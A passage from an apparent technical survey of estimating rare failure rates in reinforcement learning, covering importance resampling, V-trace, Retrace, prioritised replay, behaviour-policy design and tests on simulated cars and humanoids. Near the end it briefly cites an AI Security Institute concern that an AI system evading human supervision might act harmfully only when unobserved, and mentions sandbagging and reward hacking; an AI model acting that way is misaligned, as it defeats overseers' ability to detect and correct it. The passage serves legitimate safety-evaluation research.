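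The learner recovers the failure rate by working backwards, using each state's value to estimate the value of the state before it. Risky actions make up 1% of the draws from each state, as they would under π, so the estimates for RR, R and the start settle in turn at their true values of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. The learner doesn't have to draw a one-in-a-million event to get the last of these values, and it draws a hundred failing transitions in about 120,000 draws.

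Resampling whole runs in proportion to the trajectory weight W would lose this advantage. Failing runs make up one-eighth of the data and each has a weight of 0.000008, so the evaluator would draw one about once in a million draws. Collecting a hundred would take about 100 million draws, the same as the number of runs of π needed for plain counting. These draws take less work than new runs, but they add no information, because the expected share of failing draws is the weighted importance sampling estimate, which the evaluator can compute directly.

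Learning from single transitions does not make the data more informative. In this example, it takes about 2,700 runs in the buffer to bring the relative error of the learned failure rate down to 10%, compared with 700 for ordinary importance sampling. Each state's learned value is an average normalised by the sum of the ratios recorded in that state, and noise in these three sums accounts for the difference.

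Chaining can reduce variance when several paths lead to the same state. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, show that tabular temporal-difference learning reduces variance partly by pooling more independent trajectories. As with ratios of state visits, the three-step example has nothing to pool.

### The uncorrected states

When the learner fits a function instead of a table, the mismatch in states can cause divergence. In the two-state counterexample by Touati and colleagues, resampling keeps only the steps to the right but still draws them equally often from both states. The estimates therefore diverge for γ above 5/6, as they did with one-step Retrace.

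Sinha, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, also correct the distribution of states. They train a network to compare a small buffer of recent data with a large buffer of older data, and use it to estimate how much more often each state-action pair occurs under π than in the buffer. The learner multiplies its updates by these estimates. They also prove that the one-step Bellman update shrinks the mean squared error between two value functions by the usual factor only if the average is over π's own distribution of states and actions. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* (2021) instead learns a weight for each state that measures the state's importance to learning. Because the weight depends only on the state, the learner can apply it to transitions drawn out of order.

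In rare-failure evaluation, fully correcting the data to π's distribution would defeat the purpose of choosing μ. In the three-step example, it would reduce the failing transition's share of the total weight from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 3 million. Nearly all of the learner's updates would then be for states from which π cannot fail.

### When resampling reduces noise

For a single draw from a given buffer, the two methods have these variances:

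multiplying by the ratios: (1/n) Σρᵢ²|Δᵢ|² − |M|²

bias-corrected resampling: (m/n) Σρᵢ|Δᵢ|² − |M|²

M is the average update, which is the same for both. A mini-batch of k divides both variances by k. The only difference is that resampling replaces one factor of ρᵢ with the mean ratio m. This reduces the contribution of transitions with ratios above the mean and increases that of transitions with ratios below it.

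Schlegel and colleagues give two conditions under which resampling does at least as well. The first is that the size of the update is unrelated to the ratio, which they expect early in learning, when the estimates are randomly wrong everywhere. The second is that large updates go with large ratios, meaning that for some constant c, |Δ|² is above c/ρ for every transition with a ratio of at least m, and below c/ρ for every other transition.

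In a test designed to provoke failures, the transitions with large updates have small ratios. If all estimates in the three-step example start at 0, only the failing transition has a non-zero update, and its ratio is 0.02. A learner that multiplies updates by their ratios draws this transition once in 24 draws and takes a step of 0.02. A learner that resamples draws it once in 1,200 draws and takes a step of 1. The average step is the same, but resampling has about 52 times the variance, and still about 25 times once the estimates have reached their true values.

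The result depends on the starting estimates. If they are all 0.5, every transition at the third step has an error of the same size and the others have none. Resampling then has about half the variance, as the theorem about unrelated sizes predicts. Resampling would also do better with a more cautious μ. If μ acts riskily with probability 0.001, the failing transition has a ratio of 10, and with estimates of 0 resampling cuts the variance to about a tenth. But that policy fails only once in a billion runs, so the buffer would almost certainly contain no failures.

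The evaluator could also draw transitions by another rule and correct for the change with weights. The variance is lowest when the probability of drawing a transition is proportional to ρ|Δ|. In state RR, with the true values, this product is 0.02 × 0.99 for the risky action and 1.98 × 0.01 for the safe one. Both equal 0.0198, so uniform draws weighted by the ratios are already the best choice within that state.

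Resampling also cannot make up for a buffer in which a few transitions have nearly all the weight, because the learner will draw those few repeatedly. The effective sample size, (Σρᵢ)²/Σρᵢ², roughly measures how many samples contribute substantially to an estimate. In the three-step example, it is 51% of the buffer when weighting single transitions and 13% of the data when weighting whole runs.

### Experiments with large ratios

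Schlegel and colleagues tested the method on problems where π often takes actions that μ rarely takes. In Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid with walls and connecting hallways, π always moves down, and hitting a wall gives a reward of 1. μ moves at random, except in 25 states where it moves down only 5% of the time. A downward move therefore has a ratio of 4 in most states and 20 in those 25, and all other moves have a ratio of 0. The buffer held 2,500 transitions, each mini-batch had 16, and the results were averages over 25 repetitions.

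Resampling learned faster than the methods that multiply by ratios, and it worked over a wider range of step sizes. Its learning curve matched that of weighted importance sampling applied to the whole buffer at every update, which takes much more computation. One likely reason is that resampling never draws samples with a ratio of 0, which produce no update and on average make up at least three-quarters of uniform draws.

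The results varied more in a continuous version of Four Rooms, where a fitted function shared information between nearby states. Resampling kept a clear advantage when μ chose all directions equally often. When μ avoided moving down only in scattered parts of the grid, data from neighbouring states partly made up for the difference.

The random-walk experiment used a chain of eight states with an exit at each end and a reward of 1 for leaving on the right. In the main version, μ went right 10% of the time and π 90%, so the ratios were 9 and 1/9. With a buffer of 15,000 transitions and 100 repetitions, resampling made the updates much less noisy early in learning, but the difference almost disappeared once the estimates converged. Resampling was also about as insensitive to the step size as learning from π's own data.

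A large ratio can make an update overshoot because it multiplies the step size. With a step size of 0.01 and a ratio of 1,000, a table entry would move ten times the distance to its target. Resampling instead draws that transition more often, and each draw moves the entry by 1% of the remaining distance.

Ratios of about 1,000 did occur in the third experiment, which used the TORCS racing simulator. A neural network learned from 64 × 128 greyscale images to predict when the car would near the centre of the road if it kept steering left. The data came from a controller with random noise added to its steering. Plain resampling gave the best results over ten repetitions. It also avoided some of the variance that the ratios caused at two of the step sizes. The bias-corrected version did worse than plain resampling at the largest step size.

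These experiments compare resampling with only part of V-trace. The baseline capped the ratio of each temporal-difference error but did not pass errors back along a run, so it used neither trace coefficients nor their cap c̄. The results do not show how resampling compares with full V-trace on long recordings.

The effect of capping also depended on the problem. In the original Four Rooms, a cap of 1 did better than uncapped ratios. The cap causes no bias there because π takes only one action in each state, and the truncated weights are still zero for every other action. In the random walk, as in the mirror-image example by Schmitt and colleagues, a cap of 1 makes V-trace evaluate a policy that goes each way half the time. Without discounting, that policy exits on the right from the fourth state with probability 0.44, compared with more than 0.999 for π. Schlegel and colleagues found that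 lower caps reduced the variance but increased the bias.

Another baseline, Sarsa, learned action values and then averaged them using π's probabilities, which requires no ratios. In Four Rooms, it performed about as well as the methods that multiply by ratios. It would be the best of these methods in the three-step example because the environment is deterministic, so once the buffer contains both actions in all seven states, repeated updates give the exact failure rate.

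### Use on a driving robot

*Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* (Graves, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used bias-corrected resampling to train a small wheeled robot to stay in its lane. The robot learned to predict where in the lane it would be if it kept acting roughly as it just had, and a second learning method used these predictions to choose its steering and speed. The data came from people driving by remote control and from a simple controller, so μ's action probabilities were unknown.

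Graves and colleagues estimated μ by training a classifier to distinguish recorded actions from uniformly random ones. If the classifier gives an action probability g of being recorded, the estimate of μ is g/(1 − g) times the uniform density. They note that the method corrects only the actions and leaves μ's distribution of states unchanged, which they say is usually not a problem in practice.

On a rectangular test road, the robot never left its lane in either direction. A system that learned directly from camera images was out of its lane 3.8% of the time in one direction and 54.2% in the other. This comparison supports using learned predictions, but it does not isolate the effect of resampling, because the second system lacked both the predictions and the resampling.

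### Prioritised replay

Many learners draw unevenly from a replay buffer for a different reason, which is to spend more updates where the estimates are most wrong. Prioritised experience replay, introduced by Schaul and co-workers, draws a transition with a probability that rises with the size of its temporal-difference error. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) explains that this biases the learned values unless the learner multiplies each update by a weight proportional to 1/(N·P(i))^β, where N is the buffer size and P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i. Setting β = 1 gives the full correction.

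Leaving out the correction would badly distort the estimate of a rare failure. Suppose the learner in the three-step example multiplies its updates by the importance ratios but draws transitions in proportion to their absolute error, without correcting for this (β = 0). Failures have the largest errors, so the learner draws them too often. Its estimate for RR settles at 0.091 instead of 0.01, and its estimate of the failure rate at the start is about 760 in a million instead of one in a million.

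With the correction in place, prioritising can help information about a rare reward reach earlier states. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end. The data came from the policy under evaluation, so no importance ratios were needed. When values were stored in a table, three prioritised methods all learned faster than uniform replay. With a neural network the advantage was smaller, and the simplest method's error rose early in training, possibly because repeated draws of the rewarding transition made the network overestimate the values of nearby states. When the agent also had to improve its policy, no prioritised method consistently beat uniform replay.

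Priorities can also become outdated. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) store whole trajectories from language models and multiply each priority by exp(−age/τ), where age is the number of training steps since the model produced the trajectory. They justify the exponential by showing that the effective sample size is at most n·exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy from the old one. For whole runs of the three-step example, this limit is 15% of the sample, close to the actual 13%. Compared with training only on fresh data, replay with the age factor improved performance by 46% on a search task and 367% on the puzzle game Sokoban, while standard prioritised replay made performance worse.

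Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, return to drawing whole samples in proportion to their importance weights. They train neural networks to sample from complicated distributions, such as the distribution of shapes a molecule can take. When they added a replay buffer to ordinary training, they compared ways of drawing from it on three distributions. Drawing by importance weight gave better results on all three than drawing uniformly, by reward or by loss, but on one of them training without a buffer did better still.

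If a few samples have most of the weight, Choi and colleagues raise all weights to a power λ between 0 and 1, choosing the largest λ that keeps the effective sample size above a threshold. This stabilises training but adds some bias. For whole runs of the three-step example, λ = 0.5 would increase the effective sample size from 13% to 22% of the data. It would also increase the share of failing runs among the draws from 1 to about 760 in a million.

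## Assigning the two roles and choosing a behaviour policy that fails often

In most off-policy evaluation, the behaviour policy μ is whatever produced the data, such as a hospital's doctors or an old copy of the learner's policy. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, call such a policy "dictated by circumstance" and say this is why importance sampling often has much higher variance than running π. In a test for rare failures, the evaluator instead designs μ. The system under test is π, and μ is used only to make the estimate of π's failure rate precise.

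The best μ fails often and also produces the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as π, because the weights of the failing runs matter too. If μ concentrates on one kind of failure and rarely produces another that is just as common under π, the few runs with the second kind will have very large weights.

### What the evaluator can change

The evaluator can change the agent's actions, the inputs and events the agent encounters, or both. The weight must correct for every probability the evaluator changed. The others cancel for the same reason the environment's probabilities did earlier. In the table, x stands for an input or event, p for its natural distribution and q for the altered one.

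| What changes | Weight for one step | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | π(a given s) / μ(a given s) | Those of the actions, under π and μ |
| Inputs or events | p(x given s) / q(x given s) | Those of the altered events, before and after |
| Both | The product of the two ratios | All of the above |

Changing the actions works only if π chooses at random. A deterministic controller takes one action in each state, so any run in which μ does something else has a weight of 0. The evaluator has to change the inputs instead. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with an adversarial Markov decision process, in which the actions are disturbances and the controller is part of the environment. It cites a driving test in which the disturbances were a pedestrian's movements and the vehicle's sensor noise.

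The target "policy" in the formulas is now the natural distribution of the disturbances, and the behaviour policy is an adversary that picks worse ones. The system under test no longer appears in the weight, so the evaluator can treat it as a black box. But someone has to supply the natural distribution, and in the driving test it came from expert knowledge. If that distribution has pedestrians stepping into the road half as often as real ones do, the weights will reproduce the error.

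Changing both the policy and the environment can help when a failure depends on chance events as well as the agent's decisions. Suppose that in the three-step example the agent's skipped checks cause a failure only if the equipment has a fault, which happens in one run in a thousand. The failure rate is then one in a billion. A μ that always acts riskily fails in one run in a thousand, so estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 runs. If the evaluator also inserts the fault every time, every run fails with a weight of 0.001 × 0.01³, and a single run gives the exact failure rate.

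### The distribution with zero variance

The ordinary estimator has a variance of 0 only if W·G has the same value on every run that μ can produce, and since the estimator is unbiased, that value must be the failure rate p. A run without a failure has W·G = 0, so μ must never produce one. A failing run must have W = p. As W is Pπ(h)/Pμ(h), this means

Pμ(h) = Pπ(h)/p for every failing run h

The right-hand side is the probability that π produces the run h, given that π fails. The ideal proposal distribution therefore generates only failures, in the same proportions as π does.

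To sample from it, the evaluator needs a rule for each step. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that π takes action a in state s, given that the run goes on to fail, is

μ(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q and V are the true values for π. In words, the rule takes each action as often as π does, multiplied by how likely a failure is after it, and V(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Corso and colleagues state two assumptions under which this rule is optimal. The reward must come only at the end of the run, which the evaluator can always arrange by adding a running total to the state, and each action must determine the next state.

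The second assumption makes the weights work out. The ratio at each step is V(s)/Q(s, a), and in a deterministic environment Q(s, a) is just the value of the next state. Multiplying the ratios along a run gives

V(s₀)/V(s₁) × V(s₁)/V(s₂) × …

and everything cancels except the first numerator, which is p, and the last denominator, which is 1 because the run has failed.

In the three-step example, the rule gives the risky action a probability of 0.01 × 0.0001/0.000001 = 1 at the start, 0.01 × 0.01/0.0001 = 1 in R, and 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 1 in RR. The best μ therefore always takes the risky action, so each ratio is 0.01 and every run has a weight of one in a million.

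When a failure can happen in several ways, μ has to be random. Suppose two risky actions out of three are enough to cause a failure. The failure rate is then 0.000298. The rule now takes the risky action at the first step with probability 0.668. If it does, it takes the second risky action at the second step with probability 0.503, and otherwise at the third. If it starts with the safe action, it takes the risky action at both remaining steps. Once the failure has happened, Q is 1 for both actions and the rule goes back to following π. Every run still has a weight of exactly 0.000298.

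When the environment is random, no choice of actions can produce this distribution. The runs in which π fails contain more bad luck than usual, so the evaluator would also have to change the transitions, from p(s′ | s, a) to

p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)/Q(s, a)

The ratios again cancel along the run and leave p. If the start state is random, its distribution needs the same adjustment. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) uses this approach, treating the failure probability as a policy's value and modifying the environment's transitions towards the zero-variance distribution. In physics, Rose, Mair and Garrahan's *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) similarly uses reinforcement learning to construct dynamics under which rare trajectories become typical. Corso and colleagues point out that this approach requires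 the freedom to choose the state transitions, which many simulators do not allow.

### Why a square root appears when the outcome stays random

If the evaluator can change only the actions and the outcome also depends on chance, multiplying π by Q is no longer the best rule. For example, a delivery robot makes a single decision about which route to take. It takes a shortcut on 1% of trips and collides on 1% of those. Otherwise it takes its usual route, where it collides once in 10,000 trips. The overall collision rate is 0.000199, and each route accounts for about half of it.

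For a single decision of this kind, the mean square of W·G is

Σₐ π(a)² Q(a)/μ(a)

Q appears to the first power because G is 0 or 1, so its square is the same as G. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the sum unchanged. That requires π(a)²Q(a)/μ(a)² to be the same for every action, which gives

μ(a) ∝ π(a)√Q(a)

The table compares the two rules with running π itself.

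| Behaviour policy | Trips by the short cut | Mean square of W·G | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 1% | 0.000199 | 502,000 |
| π multiplied by Q | 50% | 0.000199 | 502,000 |
| π multiplied by √Q | 9% | 0.000119 | 300,000 |

The product rule doesn't reduce the variance here, even though it makes the robot collide about 25 times as often as π does. It halves the number of trips on the usual route, so collisions there are half as frequent and have weights of about 2. The extra noise from these collisions cancels the gain on the short cut. In a one-step problem like this, the product rule's mean square is always V times the probability that π gives to actions that can lead to failure, so the rule helps only by dropping actions that can't.

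Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, derive the general rule for the per-decision estimator over a whole run:

μ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)√u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the sum of Q(s, a)², the variance of the next state's value, and the remaining variance if the evaluator uses the best μ from then on. The evaluator computes u backwards from the last step. Both earlier rules are special cases. In a deterministic environment, the two variances are 0, so u is Q² and its square root is Q. If only a single random outcome remains, either failure or success, u is Q and its square root is √Q.

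Computing u requires the environment's transition probabilities, so Liu and colleagues also give a rule that is easier to learn. It picks the best action probabilities for the current step, assuming the agent follows π afterwards. The quantity under the square root is then the expected square of π's return after action a. A failure indicator equals its own square, so the one-step rule is π√Q whether or not the environment is random.

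In a deterministic environment this simpler rule loses some precision, because it allows for randomness in later actions that a better μ would remove. If two risky actions out of three cause a failure, this rule needs about 1,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, while the product rule needs one and π itself needs about 335,000. Liu and colleagues prove that neither of their rules has a higher variance than running π if the values in the formula are exact.

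Under either rule, μ may leave out actions that cannot lead to failure, as the always-risky policy does in the three-step example.

### The circularity, and the cross-entropy method

All these rules use Q and V, and V at the start is the failure rate the evaluator is trying to estimate. An evaluator who already knew Q and V would not need to run anything. In practice, the evaluator starts with a rough μ and improves it using the results of its runs. A rough μ is enough, because the weights correct for whichever μ is used. An estimate of Q that is ten times too high everywhere also gives the same μ as the true Q, because multiplying all the values in a state by the same factor doesn't change the action probabilities.

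The cross-entropy method, which Rubinstein and Kroese developed for rare events generally, needs a family of candidate policies and a score that shows how close each run came to failing. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current μ many times and compute the trajectory weights.
2. Rank the runs by score.
3. Set a provisional failure threshold that a fixed share of the runs reach, say the top 1%, but never set it beyond the real one.
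4. Choose the policy in the family that makes the runs past the threshold most likely, counting each in proportion to its weight.

The fourth step is a weighted maximum-likelihood fit. It minimises an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution to the new μ. (Corso and colleagues describe the third step with a maximum in their text and a minimum in their pseudocode. If higher scores are worse, the minimum is the right one.)

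In the three-step example, suppose each round has 1,000 runs, the score is the number of risky actions, and the only parameter is the probability of acting riskily at any step. In the first round, μ is π. About 30 runs contain a risky action, so the provisional threshold is one risky action. About 34% of the actions in those 30 runs are risky, so μ acts riskily 34% of the time in the second round. About 38 runs then fail, which raises the threshold to three. All the actions in those 38 runs are risky, so μ always acts riskily from the third round on.

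The score has to be graded, because if it only recorded whether a run failed, the first thousand runs would almost certainly all score 0 and the method would learn nothing.

After the last round, Corso and colleagues compute the failure rate from all the runs and their weights. This can go wrong if the evaluator weights each run using only the policy that produced it. In the example, the estimate would usually be 0 from the first round, about one in a million from the second and exactly one in a million from the third, so their average would be about a third too low. The average is still unbiased, but only because the first round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a failure, which would raise the average to over 300 in a million.

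They also describe a better formula for combining rounds, which divides Pπ(h) by the average probability of the run h under all the policies used. A failing run then has a weight of about 2.9 in a million in every round. Some 1,038 of the 3,000 runs fail, so the estimate is one in a million, the correct value. However, the formula treats the policies as fixed in advance, but the later ones depend on the earlier runs. Estimating from fresh runs of the final μ avoids this problem.

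Corso and colleagues adapted the method to long runs by letting μ depend on the state. One of their two algorithms updates μ by gradient steps from complete runs. For runs that pass the threshold, it raises the probability of the actions taken, in proportion to W. The other algorithm learns Q from stored data and then applies the product rule. They also use several policies at once, because one simple policy may not be able to represent two different ways of failing.

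In a random environment, the cross-entropy method has the same weakness as the product rule, because among all policies that change only the actions, the one closest to the ideal distribution by this divergence is exactly π multiplied by Q and divided by V. For the delivery robot, the method would lead it to take the short cut half the time, which is no better than running π.

### Searching for the lowest variance

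Hanna and colleagues avoid this weakness by minimising the variance itself. They call the problem behaviour policy search. Since the mean of W·G is fixed, minimising its variance is the same as minimising its mean square, which is the sum over all runs of Pπ(h)²G(h)²/Pμ(h). If μ has parameters θ, the gradient of this sum is

−Eμ[(W·G)² × Σₜ ∇log μ(aₜ | sₜ)]

The evaluator runs μ repeatedly, estimates the gradient from those runs, and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. This makes the actions in a run more likely in proportion to (W·G)². For a failure rate, only failing runs count, and those with the largest weights count most. As a kind of failure becomes more common under μ, its weight falls, and the updates do less to make it even more common. With a flexible enough policy, the delivery robot would end up following the square-root rule.

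Hanna and colleagues start the search from π, which is a poor choice when failures are very rare. If no run in a batch fails, the estimated gradient is 0 and μ does not change. In the three-step example, only about one in 10,000 batches of a hundred runs would contain a failure. The evaluator could instead start from a policy that already fails sometimes, such as one produced by a few rounds of the cross-entropy method.

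Step size also matters, because a step that is too large can lead to a worse μ, which makes the next gradient estimate noisier. The search changes only the actions, so it can't remove variance that comes from the environment. In a car-control example from Hanna and colleagues, a rare event multiplies the rewards by 1,000 whatever the agent does, so no behaviour policy reduces the variance due to that event.

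### Learning the behaviour policy from old data

An evaluator may have records of the system, or of similar ones, from before the test. Liu and colleagues use them to choose μ before making any new runs. Their algorithm first estimates Q by fitted Q evaluation. It then replaces each reward r with 2rQ(s, a) − r² and fits again, which gives the expected squared return that the one-step rule needs. For a failure indicator, the second fit is unnecessary because the new reward equals the old one. The records can come from several unknown policies and need not include complete runs.

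Errors in the fit don't bias the final estimate, but the fitted values must stay above 0 for every action that can lead to failure, or μ might never take that action. Liu and colleagues suggest using a network whose output is always positive.

The errors do raise the variance, though less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues prove that if every fitted value is within a fraction α of the truth, the mean square at a single decision exceeds its minimum by at most a factor of

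½(1 + 1/√(1 − α²))

Errors of up to 50% in the fit therefore raise the mean square by less than 8% above its minimum. The proof uses the Kantorovich inequality, which also covers larger errors. If the fit overstates one action's value by a factor of 100 relative to another's, the mean square is at most about three times the minimum. These factors can multiply from step to step, so the same errors can raise the mean square much more over a long run.

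When failures are rare, the records may contain none. The regression then cannot learn which actions are dangerous, and its fitted values will depend more on the network's initialization than on the system. Records of near misses could help if the evaluator first fits a graded score, as in the cross-entropy method.

### Making rare events common

Some failures start with an event that the agent doesn't cause, such as a broken network link or a gust of wind. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, leave the agent's policy alone and raise the probability of the event from its true value ε to ε̂. The weight for a step is

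ε/ε̂ if the event happens, and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it doesn't

The evaluator must know ε and be able to change it in the simulator. The evaluator doesn't need to know what happens after the event or without it, because changing ε doesn't affect either.

Their learning rule weights only the new estimate in the temporal-difference error:

w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)

Because the weight w averages 1, the fixed point is the same as if w multiplied the whole error. While learning V, the algorithm keeps two running averages for each state, one for the part of the value that comes through the rare event and one for the rest. It sets ε̂ to the first part's share of the total, starting at one half and staying strictly between 0 and 1. In a test on a telecommunications network, this raised the failure rate of each link from once in four years to about once in 54 days. *FIRE* (2022) later used the same weights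 in Q-learning for edge computing, where the rare events are infrastructure failures.

The rule for ε̂ applies the product rule to the environment instead of the agent, so it has the same weakness when the outcome stays random. Suppose a sensor drops out with probability 0.001, and the system fails with probability 0.2 if it does and 0.0001 if it doesn't. Dropout accounts for two-thirds of the failure rate, so the rule would make the sensor drop out in two-thirds of runs. If the evaluator can't influence what happens next, this is no better than leaving ε unchanged. The square-root rule would set ε̂ to about 4% and cut the number of runs needed by almost two-thirds.

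### Which estimator to use for what

A μ designed for one estimator can make another very inaccurate. The table shows what each method from the earlier sections would converge to in the three-step example if all the data came from the ideal μ, which always acts riskily. The true failure rate is one in a million.

| Estimator | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or per-decision importance sampling | 1 |
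| Weighted importance sampling | 1,000,000 |
| V-trace, whatever its caps | 1,000,000 |
| Importance resampling | 1,000,000 |
| Retrace, starting from Q = 0 | 1 |
| Retrace, starting from Q = 0.5 | about 500,000 |
| Doubly robust, if Q̂ is 0.001 for safe actions and otherwise correct | about 1,000 |

The ordinary estimator needs only the failing runs and their weights. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, and here only failing runs contribute to that sum. V-trace and importance resampling learn V from the recorded actions alone, so they estimate the value of always taking the risky action. Retrace and the doubly robust estimator average over the actions π would take, so they rely on their existing estimate for the safe action, which the data can't correct.

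Keeping some runs of π in the mixture, known as defensive importance sampling, fixes the missing data. If a tenth of all runs come from π and the weight uses the weighted average of the two policies' probabilities, no weight can exceed 10. In the three-step example, this raises the number of runs needed for a 10% relative error from one to about 11, a small increase for covering everything π can do. It also guards against failures that the evaluator didn't foresee, though a small number of runs may still miss them if they are rare under π.

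V-trace's fixed point depends on μ, as Schmitt and colleagues stress, so V-trace is unsuitable for reporting a failure rate even when μ has full support. Each improvement to μ would change the quantity the evaluator estimates, and two teams that tested the same system with different adversaries would converge on different rates. Raising the cap to the largest ratio would remove this dependence, but it may be impractical because a μ designed to produce frequent failures tends to avoid the safe actions that π prefers, which can make the ratios for those actions very large.

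The derivations so far suggest using learned values, however biased, only to choose μ. The evaluator then fixes μ, collects fresh runs, and reports the ordinary or per-decision estimate with uncut weights. Liu and colleagues do this, using fitted Q evaluation to learn the values. The value-based algorithm by Corso and colleagues also uses Q only to guide the choice of μ and computes the reported rate with uncut weights, but it pools the runs from all rounds. The doubly robust estimator can replace the ordinary one only if μ takes every action that π might take.

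Judging from its properties, Retrace looks like a reasonable choice for learning the values that guide μ. It estimates Q for each action, which the rules require, and its fixed point doesn't change when μ changes between rounds, so the evaluator can keep using old runs. V-trace and importance resampling learn only V, so the evaluator would also need to know which state each action leads to. V-trace's bias matters less in this role. In the three-step example with μ choosing evenly and a cap of 1, V-trace overstates the failure rate by a factor of 7.5, but it still gives 0 for every state that contains a safe action. The product rule would therefore choose the risky action every time, as it does with the true values.

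Learned values may sometimes be accurate enough to report. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that a least-squares form of temporal-difference learning can reach a given relative accuracy on rare events with far less data than direct simulation needs. The result covers finite-state Markov chains and doesn't carry over to neural networks, where the evaluator has no comparable way to bound the error.

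Published uses of Retrace or V-trace to estimate a failure rate are hard to find, and there may be none. *Agent57* (2020), on an agent for Atari games, describes Retrace as a method for evaluating a fixed policy, but doesn't use the result to choose a behaviour policy μ that fails often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the underlying problem among its research priorities. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* calls for ways to estimate the probability of model behaviours too rare to measure by random sampling, because an AI system trying to evade human supervision might act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision would fail to notice. The page doesn't propose off-policy estimators as a solution, and neither does AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, which covers topics such as reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests).

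## Measured results on simulated agents, vehicles and robots

In published tests on simulated systems, importance sampling has cut the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate by a factor of about 14 to well over 100. Some estimates in the same tests were half the true rate or lower, often because the proposal distribution missed a kind of failure.

In all the studies below, the evaluator changes the system's circumstances, such as its starting position, the wind or the ground it walks on, so π is the natural distribution of those circumstances and μ is a learned one. The reported rates are ordinary weighted averages with unclipped ratios.

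### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested an agent that drove a car in the TORCS racing simulator and another that kept a simulated humanoid standing. The driving agent failed if it hit a wall, and the humanoid agent failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. V-trace was used in training the driving agent but not in the evaluation. The only signal was whether a run had failed, so there was no graded score for the cross-entropy method to use. The humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes and had trained for fewer than 300,000, so its own failures were too few to learn from.

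The evaluators changed only the starting conditions of each episode, either the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. The weight is therefore a single ratio, even though an episode could last 3,600 steps on the track and 1,000 for the humanoid.

To choose the starts, they trained a network f(x) to predict the probability of failure from start x. Its training data came from earlier stages of the agent's training, when failures were more common, and from versions that added random noise to their actions. Each test episode then had three steps:

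1. Draw a start x from the natural distribution and accept it with probability √f(x), repeating until one is accepted.
2. Run the agent from that start.
3. If it fails, count the failure with weight Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over many natural starts.

The square-root rule applies when outcomes stay partly random. Rejecting starts takes little compute because the evaluator runs the agent only from accepted starts. As with Q earlier, only the relative sizes of f matter, so weaker agents can provide useful data even if they fail far more often, as long as they fail from the same starts as the finished agent.

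Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates with 5 million ordinary episodes for the driving agent and 20 million for the humanoid. They counted how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The driving agent needed 750 weighted episodes instead of 11,000 ordinary ones, a 14-fold reduction. The humanoid needed 15,000 instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction. A factor of three is a loose standard, since 510,000 ordinary humanoid episodes contain only about five falls. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 11 million ordinary episodes.

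Finding a single failure took much less testing than estimating the failure rate, because a search can concentrate on the worst starting conditions and ignore other ways of failing. The median reduction was 198-fold on the track and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

The weighted estimates also helped to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using ordinary testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

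### If the finished agent fails differently

The predictor f can be badly wrong if the finished agent fails in ways that the weaker ones did not. The estimator is still unbiased as long as f is above 0 wherever failure is possible, but an estimate from a sample of realistic size will often be too low.

Suppose half of the agent's failures come from familiar starts with f = 0.25, and half from a new kind of start with f = 0.0001. The evaluator accepts the familiar starts with probability 0.5 and the new ones with probability 0.01. On average, one sampled failure in 51 is of the new kind, and it has 50 times the weight of a familiar one. A sample with 50 failures has a 37% chance of containing none of the new kind. If it has none, the estimate is about half the true rate, but its computed relative error is only about 14% because all 50 weights are equal.

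Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the failures during training look nothing like those of the final agent. In one comparison, they reran the starts that had caused failures during training. For one of five humanoid agents, none of those starts caused a fall, although the agent still fell from other starts. The network could still identify starts similar to those earlier failures.

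The paper describes several safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually gives scores that are too high, which is safer than scores that are too low. For the humanoid, the predictor was a network that raises its score for starts unlike any in its training data. An evaluator can also run ordinary episodes alongside the weighted ones, and use the ordinary estimate if the ordinary episodes produce several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes, but it doesn't help with a new kind of failure that is too rare to appear in the ordinary episodes.

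In these two tests, the agreement with the true rates is good evidence that the predictor missed no important kind of failure. Getting that evidence required millions of ordinary episodes, which an evaluator would normally want to avoid running.

### Two learned adversaries on a pendulum

Corso and colleagues changed the disturbances during a run, so their weights are products of ratios. They tested their two adaptive algorithms on a controller that balances an inverted pendulum for 20 steps while random torques push it. The adversary μ chooses each torque based on the pendulum's current state. The pendulum can fall left or right.

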